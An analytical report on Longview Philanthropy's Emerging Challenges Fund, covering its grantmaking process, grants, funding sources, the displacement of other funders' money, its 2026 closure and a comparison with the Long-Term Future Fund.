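# Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund and its advising of major donors

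## Longview's advising business and its public fund

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit advisory firm that helps wealthy people decide where to give money to reduce catastrophic risks, mainly those from advanced AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. From August 2022 it also ran a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which accepted donations from anyone. The ECF was a small part of a much larger advisory operation and has now closed. According to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, donations received by 30 September 2026 go into a final round of grants, and Longview plans to publish a final report late in the year.

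Donor advising means helping a donor decide where to give, while the donor keeps the final decision. A pooled fund combines gifts from many donors, and the fund's managers choose the grants. Longview uses "private fund" to mean a pooled fund that accepts only large donors and reports to them rather than to the public.

### Free advice for large donors

Longview's main product is free advice, and access depends on how much a person donates. On its homepage, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, Longview offers donors who give over $1 million a year a tailored education in the risks, grant recommendations, and reports on how those grants turned out. A fuller list Longview posted in late 2024 adds lecture series, residential summits, strategic planning and due diligence on recipients, all at no cost.

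Longview Philanthropy sends donors its recommendations as written reports. It promises on its *Grantmaking* page that each report will explain how the grant should lead to impact, give the best case against making it, and include numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring results. If the donor approves, Longview's staff check the recipient's governance and legal registration and help move the money, often from a private foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose holder suggests where the money goes). Later they check in with the grantee and consider questions such as whether they would make the same grant again.

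It is hard to judge from outside how consistently they do all this. The best evidence comes from Giving What We Can (GWWC), which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its researcher Townsend (2023) found in *Evaluation report* that forecasts were an optional part of Longview's process, and that staff scored them only when a grant came up for renewal.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy lowered its threshold for donors interested in AI safety, announcing a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to the field and already accept the case for doing so. They get an introductory call with the chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, or one of the AI grantmakers, who then matches them with grants that suit their interests, location or industry. They also get the AI team's top recommendations and access to a private AI fund. Longview will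 host a dinner or a question-and-answer session for groups of such donors, as it did for some finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company in February 2025.

Longview explained that the biggest funders leave gaps. They are unlikely to pay for some projects in full, and other projects need a wider mix of donors or can take money only from certain kinds of donors, such as those in a particular country. Longview estimated that a gift filling such a gap could be worth several times as much as money from existing donors, though the announcement included no calculation to support this. Longview added that its core work was still with much richer people, roughly those at the level of the Giving Pledge, the public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. It referred donors below $100,000 to the ECF.

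### Three routes for a donor's money

Until 2026, a donor who trusted Longview's judgement could act on it by making a grant directly or by giving to a private fund or the public one.

| Route | Who chooses the grant | Who may give | Minimum | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant on Longview's advice | The donor | Major donors | Over $1 million a year for the full service; over $100,000 a year for AI recommendations | The donor |
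| Private fund | Longview's grantmakers | Major donors | Over $100,000 | Donors to the fund and, for the Frontier AI Fund's first report, prospective donors at that level |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Longview's grantmakers, by recommendation to GWWC | Anyone, until the closure | None stated | The public |

The donor has a veto only on the direct route. Managers have much the same power over the private and public funds, which differ in who can join and who can read about the grants. Longview Philanthropy (2025) explained in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that sending private reports to donors lets it back projects that are confidential, or more ambitious and more likely to fail, but an ECF grant needed a case that Longview could make in public to a wide range of donors.

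Even less is public about direct grants. Giving What We Can notes that many of Longview's recommendations are not public, so outsiders can learn far more about the ECF's grants than about most of Longview's work.

In November 2025, Longview listed three private funds, covering frontier AI, nuclear weapons policy, and "digital sentience", meaning research and field-building on the possible welfare of AI systems. A year earlier, it had described the nuclear fund as a public fund, open to all donors like the ECF.

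The Frontier AI Fund is the most useful fund to compare with the ECF because Longview has published figures for it. It opened in December 2024 and had raised $8.6 million by the time Longview announced its $100,000 service. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page reported that by September 2025 it had raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of just over $600,000 each. The recipients worked on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy. Longview can use the fund to start new organisations, expand existing ones or answer urgent requests. No newer figures on its size have appeared, and by August 2026 Longview had removed the dollar amounts from the page and kept only the number of grantees.

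### How Giving What We Can started the public fund

The idea for the ECF came from outside the advising business. On 11 August 2022, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris, 2022) presented it as a joint project of Longview and GWWC. The fund's original name referred to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

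Longview's accounts suggest that it and GWWC started the fund together. Longview wrote "we launched the fund" in the closing notice, and its *About* page describes partnering with GWWC to create it. Townsend's account is more specific. He writes that GWWC initiated the fund, pushed for its creation, and then asked Longview to choose the grants because of its reputation and compatible aims. GWWC wanted a fund for donors who preferred larger organisations whose work they could understand without much background. Townsend's account is probably more reliable, since he gave it to disclose a conflict of interest in GWWC evaluating a fund it had created.

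In the fund's first fifteen months, Longview picked the grants and Giving What We Can (GWWC) handled communication with the public. GWWC wrote the launch copy and the first grants report, in December 2022, when it announced four grants totalling $175,000. It also wrote the later reports, with help from Longview. Townsend acknowledged that the public reports left out the possible downsides of grants, which Longview's internal papers nearly always discussed, and he laid much of the blame on GWWC. Small donors who read the reports therefore got a rosier picture of the grants than Longview's grantmakers had.

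In November 2023 GWWC gave up the job so that it could assess the fund more impartially. Longview took full ownership, began publishing its own reports and renamed the fund the Emerging Challenges Fund. The method of choosing grants did not change. The two organizations were not fully separate at the time, because both were still projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures. Longview is now a separate public charity in the United States with a not-for-profit subsidiary in Britain, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* page.

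GWWC's one remaining role, which it kept to the end, was to receive the money. According to a copy of the fund's older page on a grant-search site, Granted AI's *Emerging Challenges Fund* listing, a gift through GWWC's website was legally a donation to GWWC, and all payments out of the fund followed Longview's recommendations. Longview therefore formally advised GWWC much as it advises a rich donor, but in practice it had the control of a fund manager. Its description of its grantmaking lists the ECF beside the private funds as a source from which Longview itself makes transfers. The arrangement also explains why the deadline for the last round depended on when GWWC received a donation, and why GWWC is the one contacting people who had set up recurring gifts.

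On the same older page, Longview told readers looking into the ECF that helping major donors was "the source of most of our impact".

### The fund's share of the money

In November 2025 Longview reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million to the ECF "in 2025". The dollar amount is consistent with an annual figure. It can't be a running total, because the amounts in the fund's reports for its 2022, 2023 and 2024 grants already add up to about $2.2 million. Adding the two gives roughly $3.7 million, which agrees with the "more than $3.5 million" that Longview gives for all the fund's grants.

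Longview's figure of 2,171 donors in 2025 is more doubtful. In its closing notice, Longview counts "more than 2,000 donors" over all four years. If 2,171 people had given in 2025 alone, the four-year count should be much higher, unless almost everyone who ever gave did so that year. More likely, 2,171 was the cumulative number of donors and Longview attached it to the wrong period. If so, the average donor gave about $1,600 over the life of the fund, compared with a threshold of $100,000 for the private funds.

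In the same November post, Longview put the total for all its work in 2025 at over $50 million. The ECF's $1.5 million is at most 3% of that, and the true share was lower because the year's total kept rising as counting continued. Longview Philanthropy's *People Operations Associate* (2026), a job advert from the spring, puts the money that went to AI safety alone in 2025 at more than $60 million. A second advert, Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, puts the total across all causes at more than $70 million. The ECF's share of that last figure is about 2%.

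Longview says it directed roughly $100 million between 2018 and 2024, and 2025 brings the total to about $170 million. The ECF's $3.5 million is again about 2% of that, though the periods don't match exactly because the fund started later and continued into 2026. The Frontier AI Fund raised more than five times as much in nine months as the ECF granted in four years.

All of these totals count money as "directed" whether Longview paid it out itself or donors gave it on Longview's advice. Some of those donors might have supported the same organisations anyway, so the totals may be well above the amount that Longview caused people to give.

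The gap was set to widen, as Longview's target for 2026 is about $200 million, which it expects would make it the second-largest grantmaker in AI safety. An outsider's estimate of $350 million for 2026 also circulates, but its starting point looks wrong. It doubles the rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, to cover a full year. Longview's adverts put the total at $166 million or more by the end of 2025, so the website was probably out of date when the outsider read it. Starting from $166 million, the same method gives $200 million, which matches Longview's target.

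### Who pays for the free advice

Longview charges no fees and had 23 full-time staff in April 2026. It raises the money for their salaries separately from the money it directs. The profile *Longview Philanthropy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert among the backers, along with other unnamed philanthropists and foundations.

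Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, is first on that list. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In October 2024 it recommended a grant of $15,162,840 for Longview's operating costs, and by July 2025 it listed the grant at $15,961,273. It also recorded four earlier grants for the same purpose, totaling about $4 million. The October 2024 grant alone is more than four times the total the ECF ever paid out.

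Longview argues that this support lets it give independent advice. That is plainly right in one respect, because its income doesn't depend on a donor accepting a recommendation, as a commission would. Independence from Open Philanthropy is harder to claim. Longview's services include helping donors fund projects that the largest funders won't, and Open Philanthropy, the largest of those funders, pays a good share of the cost of finding them.

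## Shared staff, selection and grantees

The ECF's grants came out of the same investigations that Longview runs for wealthy donors, and the fund had no separate research operation. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the report on the first round, explained that Longview's staff spent thousands of hours a year looking for cost-effective projects in general, then chose those that fell within the fund's scope. When a reader asked at the launch whether organisations could apply, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can answered that the fund would not take applications for the time being.

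### From longlist to payment

Longview first looks for neglected problems where quick progress is possible and a solution would matter enormously. Its researchers and outside experts then suggest projects for a longlist, and its grantmakers investigate the most promising ones.

Longview Philanthropy investigates a potential grant in two stages. In the first, the grantmaker asks what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, and what would happen if Longview didn't recommend it, since another funder might pay anyway. The grantmaker also assesses the competence of the key people, the track record of similar work, the likely cost-effectiveness, and how the project could fail or do harm. In the second stage, the grantmaker resolves any remaining questions, settles the budget and makes concrete predictions.

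Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of its team regard it as exceptional. It doesn't define "exceptional" on its grantmaking page, so the recommendation depends heavily on those members' judgement.

If a donor finds the written case for the grant stronger than the case against it, the donor pays. Longview can also pay from one of its funds, which included the ECF until it closed. The grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions from Longview or the donor. Staff later ask whether the grant has made the world better and whether it has changed their view of that type of work, and they investigate again before renewing the grant.

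### What Giving What We Can found in 2023

GWWC briefly examined this process for its November 2023 evaluation. Townsend estimated that GWWC spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it assessed, much of it on planning and correspondence.

The evaluators saw almost the full case for several ECF grants. For the rest, they saw only what Longview had written for donors, which generally covered fewer considerations than its staff had discussed. They also read some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, along with internal process documents and an annotated list of advisers. They saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined to fund, so they learned little about how it rejects projects.

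GWWC also had a conflict of interest because it created the fund. Neither Townsend nor his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Townsend disclosed these problems and called the work a "minimum-viable-product attempt".

Townsend described one ECF grant in some detail without naming the recipient. Another funder had referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best-qualified people for the job, and discussed the case with the previous funder. It checked the staff's references, considered what would happen without the grant, and made funding conditional on performance in the first year. The evaluators looked for missing considerations or bad inferences and found none that mattered. But the project was in a technical field they didn't know, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most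 of the key premises.

GWWC could check more about an older grant, made outside the ECF to an organisation it knew well. Longview had made forecasts about the grantee but never comprehensively scored them. GWWC scored them from public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected. This is encouraging, but it is the only such check Townsend describes. He also noticed that Longview's papers on this grant contained nothing negative about the people involved, which suggested to him that they were not entirely even-handed.

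Townsend's overall impression was very positive. He was surprised by the breadth of Longview's network, and he thought its staff were good at identifying the most important considerations and explaining how these led to a decision. His criticisms were mostly about consistency. At least one investigation included little discussion of how large the grant should be. The amount of written reasoning varied widely, although larger grants tended to get more. Staff also did not always make forecasts or check them afterwards.

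Longview also had no standard measure of a grant's benefits and no fixed bar for funding, whereas several other evaluators that GWWC studied had both. It ranked its options informally and funded the highest-ranked first, while considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to another funder. Townsend accepted Longview's reply that keeping a bar up to date would take time away from finding and assessing grants, and that it made few enough grants to compare them directly.

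Longview said it would consider changing its approach if it started making many more grants. It has since grown a great deal, supporting more than 50 projects in 2025. Its published process still includes no score or bar, and the argument that it makes too few grants to need one is weaker than it was in 2023.

### The fund's two extra tests

Before giving a project ECF money, Longview also asked whether the project had a legible theory of impact and whether it would benefit from diverse funding. A legible theory of impact meant a public account, convincing to a wide range of donors, of how the project's work would reduce risk. As an example of the benefit of diverse funding, a policy group might need to show that it doesn't speak for one billionaire or for the AI industry, and having 2,000 small donors could help it do so.

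Longview treated the tests more as preferences than as strict rules, and its wording changed over time. In 2022 a project could qualify by passing either one. In 2024 Longview wrote that it would "prefer" projects that passed both. By November 2025 it said every grantee must have a public case for impact, but acknowledged that grantees passed the diversity test "often, though not always".

Projects that failed these tests could still get money from Longview's private funds. The Digital Sentience Fund probably supports some such projects. When Longview advertised its funds in November 2025, commenter Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, because he expected the latter to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused recruitment. Its manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, replied that fairly broad recruitment is necessary because the field needs researchers,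 engineers and lawyers who mostly don't exist yet. Longview would have trouble presenting this work as something a wide range of donors would appreciate if a reader who trusts its other AI grants doubts the work's value.

Freitas-Groff also estimated that about half of the money was for building the field, 40% for research, and the rest for work with AI companies and other projects. His figures combined the fund's grants with donations made on Longview's advice, which suggests he thinks of the two as one portfolio.

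### Four managers with other jobs

Freitas-Groff was one of the ECF's four managers too. All four held other posts at Longview, according to the biographies that Longview Philanthropy published with the closing notice:

- Simran Dhaliwal is the chief executive and coordinates research, grantmaking and donor advising.
- Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy programme. He previously led grantmaking in nuclear security at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, for more than a decade.
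- Matthew Gentzel investigates grants for the nuclear programme as a program officer.
- Zach Freitas-Groff investigates AI grants as a program officer.

Robichaud and Gentzel also run the private nuclear fund, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page. Granted AI's older copy of the ECF page lists a fifth manager, an AI grantmaker named Aidan. This was almost certainly Aidan O'Gara, whom Longview named as the contact for people interested in the Frontier AI Fund.

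None of the four specialised in biosecurity, although it was one of the fund's three areas. Longview Philanthropy's published staff list has an AI team and a nuclear team but no biosecurity team. Outside advisers may have made up for this. Townsend thought Longview's advisers let it make grants in fields where it lacked technical expertise. Giving What We Can told donors that everyone at Longview played some part in the fund's decisions.

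### The grants

The first round, in December 2022, went to four organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, received $70,000, and SecureBio, which works on preventing and detecting engineered pandemics, received $60,000. Longview also recommended $30,000 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and $15,000 for the nuclear work of the Council on Strategic Risks.

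The table lists the grants for the next two years. The last column shows which projects, according to Longview, also got money from its nuclear fund or from partners acting on its recommendation.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Work | Other money through Longview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals | $220,000 | Testing AI models for dangerous abilities | Yes |
| 2023 | Harvard University | $110,000 | Studying how AI models work internally | Yes |
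| 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Finding weaknesses in superhuman AI systems | None reported |
| 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Discouraging state biological weapons programmes | None reported |
| 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Employing a director of research and administration | None reported |
| 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Studying how conflicts could escalate to nuclear war | Yes |
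| 2023 | Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | Planning research on germ-killing ultraviolet light | Yes |
| 2023 | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Reducing bias in nuclear decisions | Yes |
| 2024 | Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Helping to draft the EU's AI Code of Practice | None reported |
| 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | None reported |
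| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government | None reported |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advising on biosecurity and AI policy | None reported |
| 2024 | Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Convening unofficial US–China talks | Yes |

Projects that also received other Longview money accounted for 62% of the ECF's spending in 2023 but only 4% in 2024. The fund may have become better at finding projects that Longview's other donors wouldn't cover. But the 2023 projects had an extra year to attract more money before Longview published this information in late 2024, so the real change could be smaller.

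The reasons for individual grants are consistent with some filling gaps and others topping up larger budgets. According to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, an epidemiology group, had trouble paying for administration because governments and foundations generally restricted their money to research. Longview chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative project as probably the most promising work that the Initiative's biosecurity team couldn't otherwise afford. METR had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, but it needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, so the ECF's $220,000 could cover only a small part of its plans.

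Longview made six more ECF grants in 2025. It announced them by type:

- Some grantees worked on policy for advanced AI in the United States and Europe, including by training people for government jobs and arranging US–China discussions about AI and arms control.
- Others did research on what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up the misuse of biology, and how rapid AI progress might affect society.

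All of these descriptions involve AI, even those that touch on biology or arms control. The fund still presented itself as covering three separate risks, but by then all of its grants seem to have involved AI. The fund's published totals leave roughly $1.3 million for 2025 and any grants in 2026 before the closing notice.

### The European Code of Practice

Longview cited the $733,000 for the six European groups as an example of a grant suited to the ECF. That money made up 57% of the fund's 2024 spending.

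The EU's AI Act places duties on companies providing general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risks. The Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet those duties while official technical standards are still being prepared. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it under the European Commission's direction. The Commission had released the final version by late July 2025, and the duties took effect on 2 August. Companies that sign the Code can comply more simply, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025).

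A large AI company can assign paid staff to a process like this, but a small charity may have to find money for a salary at short notice to take part. Longview called its grants, which averaged about $122,000 per group, "emergency support". Another funder's grants for work on the Act were much smaller. The European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use* reports ten grants totalling €400,000 to organisations promoting social justice in the Act's implementation.

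Longview gave three reasons for using the ECF, one of which was legibility. A donor doesn't need to understand machine learning to see why people outside the industry should help write its rules.

Another was that the groups needed several sources of money to stay "credibly independent from any single interest group". The ECF helped with this because its money came from many people. However, one grantmaker chose all six recipients, and Open Philanthropy paid much of that grantmaker's running costs. A critic concerned with who selects the groups, as well as who pays them, would have had reason to be less impressed.

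Longview's remaining reason was speed, since the ECF already held the money and Longview didn't have to find a donor and wait for approval. This advantage was probably greatest in 2024, because the Frontier AI Fund, which can also answer urgent requests, didn't open until that December. However, pooled money was not always paid out quickly. GWWC published its August 2023 report two months late, partly because of delays in paying the grants, and apologised.

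Longview described these grants, and its reasons for making them, before the Code was finished, so its description can't show whether the six groups changed the text.

### Grantees with more than one source of Longview money

Tax filings partly show how far the ECF's grantees overlapped with Longview's other recipients. Kindora, a site that compiles information about grantmakers, has published a list of grants that Longview's American charity reported. The list doesn't identify which fund or donor supplied the money, but the amounts offer some clues.

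The clearest case is the Horizon Institute, which received $150,000 from the ECF in 2024. Kindora lists payments to it of $116,285 for 2025 and $1.6 million for 2026. The $1.6 million is more than the ECF had granted in total since the end of 2024, so at least some of it must have come from another Longview source. Probably nearly all of it did, since the ECF also had other grantees to pay.

Longview reported that METR's 2023 project received additional money from a partner or another fund. Kindora lists a further $173,000 for 2026, which could be another private grant or the ECF's own 2025 grant for evaluating AI systems.

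Kindora lists a $50,000 payment to Pacific Forum for a US–China dialogue. This is probably the ECF grant, which had the same amount and purpose. Longview's partners also contributed to the project, but Kindora lists no second payment. They may have paid Pacific Forum directly, in which case their contribution would not appear in Longview's filings.

Rethink Priorities received $30,000 in the ECF's first round. Kindora lists later payments to the organization of $403,983 for research on AI systems and $219,000 for work on AI governance in Europe. The European payment may well be part of the Code of Practice grants, because payments to two other recipients have an identically worded purpose. The three payments with that wording total about $289,000, or 39% of the $733,000.

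Public information is not enough to measure the full overlap, because most of Longview's private recommendations are unpublished. Kindora's list for 2026 adds up to $6.2 million, while Longview directed more than $70 million in 2025. Outsiders who track the field don't have the missing data either. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of the main funders, counts 226 grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 but leaves Longview's number blank.

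## What a gift to the fund changed, and why Longview closed it

Donors to the ECF could see which organisations received its money. It was much harder to know what those organisations would have received without the fund, because Longview also advised richer donors who might have paid for the same work. A gift is fungible to the degree that it leads another funder to give less to the same grantee and more elsewhere. The effect of a highly fungible gift depends on what the other funder does with the money it saves.

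### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a research group needs $200,000, and a donor whom Longview advises would have paid all of it. The ECF pays $50,000, so the donor pays only $150,000. The group gets $200,000 either way, so the ECF's donors have changed only what happens to the $50,000 that the larger donor still has.

If the larger donor gives the money to the next project on Longview's list, the ECF's donors have in effect paid for that second project. Someone who trusts Longview's ranking loses only the difference in value between the two projects, which may be small. But the second project may be one that the ECF would never have funded. Longview's private recommendations include confidential and riskier work, so a gift to a fund that required legible projects could increase spending on illegible ones. Likewise, someone who gave out of concern about pandemics could end up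 increasing spending on AI.

If the larger donor instead spends the $50,000 on an art museum or a house, the ECF gift adds nothing to work on catastrophic risks. If the money stays in that donor's foundation for a few years, the gift may add something later.

The third possibility is that the larger donor would not have paid more than $150,000 and no other funder would have covered the rest. In that case, the ECF's $50,000 pays for the last quarter of the project. The ECF's donors don't need to share anyone else's priorities, as long as they think the research group is worth funding. But those who usually trust the larger funders have reason to be a little wary, because a funder that looked at the project and declined may have had a good reason.

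| What happens to the $50,000 | ECF donor who shares the larger funder's values | ECF donor who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The larger donor gives it to Longview's next project | Nearly the full benefit | Little benefit, or harm if the donor objects to the next project |
| The larger donor spends it on something else | Only as much benefit as the other purchase is worth to them | Little or none |
| No other funder would have paid it | The full benefit of the extra work | The full benefit, if the donor values this grantee |

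A real fund's grants mix these cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other funders would have paid for 80% of what the ECF funded, and that three-quarters of the money they save goes to similar work. Of each $50,000 in gifts, $10,000 pays for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. The other $40,000 replaces other funders' money, $30,000 of which goes to similar work. The $50,000 therefore provides $40,000 of benefit to a donor who values all of this work equally, but $10,000 to one who values only the ECF's grantees.

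Nobody has published actual figures for either percentage. The closest measure is the share of ECF spending that went to projects that also received other money through Longview. It is a poor substitute, because a project with two funders may have needed more than either would give, and a project funded only by the ECF may have had another willing funder who dropped out once the ECF paid.

### What the founders expected in 2022

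Townsend and colleagues, who set up the fund, wrote in the launch post that major funders would often respond to its grants by giving less to the same organisations. They didn't regard this as a major issue, mainly because the money saved would go to other good work. But they warned that donors whose values differed from those of Open Philanthropy, or from those behind Longview's other work, might not want to give.

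They also argued that more total funding meant more projects funded. As evidence that good projects lacked funding, they noted that the Future Fund, a large funder linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. That is weak evidence by itself, because a low acceptance rate could also mean that most applications were poor.

They also argued that, although the early grants would probably be fungible, a larger fund could eventually afford its own grantmaking and find projects that nobody else would have supported. The post's best case was a path like that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The ECF stayed small and never had research of its own, so growth never solved the fungibility problem.

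The comments on the post were mostly about legibility. Nuño Sempere suspected that the best opportunities would be too hard to explain to pass the fund's test. A commenter called Linch replied that this was less of a problem than it looked, since a skilled grantmaker could recognise a great but illegible project and pass it to another funder. Another, calebp of EA Funds (a group of pooled funds), said such projects already had good sources of money. He wasn't neutral, because he had been involved in planning the new fund.

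Townsend's reply to Sempere shows that some of the displacement was intended. He expected the fund to raise the total money available and individual donors to cover more of the work that was easy to understand, which would leave large funders with more for everything else. That's a sensible division of labour if everyone wants roughly the same things. It also means that a small donor who chose the fund because its grants were easy to understand was partly paying for harder-to-understand grants, by freeing up large funders' money.

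### Why Giving What We Can didn't count it as a fault

A year later, GWWC evaluated the ECF and reached much the same view. Townsend found that the ECF often supported projects that a philanthropist advised by Longview, or another funder, would otherwise have funded. He thought this was more likely with the ECF than with the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund known for small grants to individuals and new projects.

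He gave two reasons for recommending the ECF anyway. The displaced funder might use its money well elsewhere, and Longview might be better placed to make the grant, for instance because it could give the grantee more support afterwards. On this view, donors needed to know about more than the quality of the ECF's own grants, so GWWC also looked at Longview's grantmaking outside the fund and at how well Longview coordinated with others.

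The evidence on coordination was mostly indirect. Townsend saw references to Longview and another funder agreeing to support the same project, setting the amounts together, and sharing their reasoning. He was confident Longview talked to other funders, but said he hadn't checked detailed examples. In one older case outside the ECF, several funders wanted to support the same grantee. Longview calculated its contribution in a way meant to stop each from holding back in the hope that another would pay. The calculation was redacted.

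GWWC's argument holds if the larger funder moves its money to work of similar value. Longview is well placed to encourage this, because it can offer an advised donor another project as soon as the first is fully funded. But the donor makes the final decision, and Townsend doesn't report any case in which GWWC tracked where the saved money went next. GWWC had reason to believe that Longview's other grants were good, but much less reason to believe that every dollar saved went to them.

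Longview came to write about displacement as more of a problem. Its report on the 2024 grants described the fund's aim as finding gaps that other donors "cannot or will not fill". Longview Philanthropy's *Should you donate through funds*, from November 2025, treats displacement as a mistake that funds can help donors avoid, and says that supporting organisations not on track to be fully funded does far more good. This can be consistent with the launch post, since a fund manager who knows other donors' plans can choose when to displace them. Still, donors in 2022 had read that the ECF's grants would often replace other money, and donors in 2025 would have expected it to fill gaps instead.

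The same article describes a "waiting game" in which several donors want to fund a project but each waits to see whether another will pay, leaving the grantee short of money in the meantime. A pooled fund can end the wait by paying at once. One commenter replied that this mattered more for mid-sized and large donors than for small ones. That seems right, because a donor wouldn't delay a $200,000 grant to see what someone with $1,600 will do, although the ECF as a whole was big enough for other donors to take into account.

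Another commenter gave a reason why a donor might not share the larger funders' values. People who worry about AI disagree about how hard it will be to keep advanced systems under control. The commenter thought nearly all the grantmakers were closer to the researcher Paul Christiano than to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic, and named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the only exception. If that's accurate, a donor who agreed with Yudkowsky would have had a reason to hesitate about giving to the ECF even when its grant looked good, because the grant would probably have freed money for another funder closer to Christiano.

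### Many donors, one adviser

The ECF could help grantees even if its grants completely displaced other funding. In the invented example, the research group receives $200,000 with or without the fund. With the fund, though, a quarter of the money comes from many ordinary donors, which may help the group show its independence. Townsend and colleagues expected many grantees to prefer such money, and Linch called this the most exciting of the effects Townsend had listed.

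How much the money helps depends on what the grantee needs to prove. Money from small donors can replace company money. As with the European grants, though, it does less to answer a critic who objects that one adviser, paid for largely by major funders, chose the recipients. The large funders also supplied some of the judgement. When Sempere asked about the managers' limited background in AI and biology, Townsend said grants in those areas would rely heavily on outside expertise, including Open Philanthropy's work.

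Having several sources of money also protects a grantee if one of them stops paying. The ECF provided less of this protection than its 2,000 donors might suggest. If Longview lost confidence in a group, it could stop recommending the group to its advised donors and stop paying it from the ECF in the same month, and the ECF's donors would have had no say. A professional fundraiser who commented on Longview's article similarly wrote that charities become less stable when most of their money comes through a few large funds, and that direct gifts help them spread the risk.

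So the benefit was probably real but narrow, and it's hard to say how often it mattered. Neither Longview nor GWWC seems to have published a case in which an official, journalist or critic took a group more seriously because the ECF had funded some of its work. This argument doesn't apply to grantees that didn't pass Longview's test of benefiting from diverse funding. For them, the value of the gift depends on who else would have funded the work.

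### The closure

Longview announced the end of the fund in an undated notice on the ECF's page. It did so by 31 August 2026, because GWWC's response was online by then. GWWC refers readers to Longview's "announcement post" for the reasons the fund closed. This is probably the notice, as Longview doesn't seem to have published a separate post.

The final round includes the gifts that Giving What We Can (GWWC) received by the 30 September 2026 deadline and some money from GWWC's own pooled fund, the Risks and Resilience Fund. Since 2023, that fund had split its money between the ECF and the Long-Term Future Fund. GWWC's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that donations it received before October would still go to those two funds, although both were closing, because GWWC believed that each could still spend the money well. Longview planned to make the last grants in late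 2026, and on 21 November its notice still described the final report as planned.

Longview Philanthropy's only stated reason for closing the ECF was that running a public fund across several causes well takes "sustained time and attention", while its comparative advantage is in advising major donors. Longview thinks its staff can do more good with the same hours by advising these donors, even if they could also run the fund competently. It called the decision difficult and said it was proud of the fund's work.

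The fund's history fits this explanation. Longview promised in the launch post to make grants about once a quarter. A year later it had reported on only one round, and a commenter asked when the next one was coming. From 2024 Longview reported on the grants annually. A fund covering several causes also fit less and less well with how Longview had grown. Longview expected to enter 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and it mentioned none for biosecurity.

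The fund was small beside Longview's other work, which probably made the decision to close it easier, though Longview's notice doesn't mention this. A public fund has to publish reports, maintain a donation page and answer donors' questions whether it raises $1 million or $50 million, so these fixed costs take up a larger share of a small fund.

The notice also doesn't mention fungibility. If other funders would have paid for most of the ECF's grants, closing it costs the grantees little, and Longview may have thought so. But there is no evidence that this influenced the decision, and as late as November 2025 Longview was still asking the public for money to give to organisations it would investigate in 2026. If Longview's private funds and advised donors fully replace the money lost by the fund's recent grantees in 2027, the ECF was probably displacing more giving from those sources than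 its later reports implied.

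## The fund compared with the Long-Term Future Fund and other pooled funds

For most of the ECF's existence, small donors who wanted specialists to spend their money on reducing catastrophic risks had one other obvious choice, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds opened in 2017. Townsend recalled that GWWC saw the ECF as a complement to the LTFF, whose smaller projects could be hard to understand for people who didn't know the field.

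### Many small grants and a few large ones

According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million by the time it closed, an average of about $42,000 each. The grants on the ECF's 2024 list total about $1.3 million for ten organisations, an average of $129,000 each. Across all years, the LTFF paid out about ten times as much as the ECF and made roughly thirty times as many grants.

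| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | AI, biological and nuclear risks, though mostly AI by 2025 | Anything longtermist, though mostly AI risk in its last years |
| Typical grantee | An established organisation | An individual or a small new project |
| Average grant | About $129,000 in 2024 | About $42,000 since 2017 |
| Applications | None; Longview found its own candidates | Open to anyone |
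| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Public reporting in 2023 | More detail, but little on possible downsides | Less detail, but more even-handed |
| Chance of displacing other funders' money | Higher | Lower |

The judgements about time, reporting and displacement are Townsend's, from 2023.

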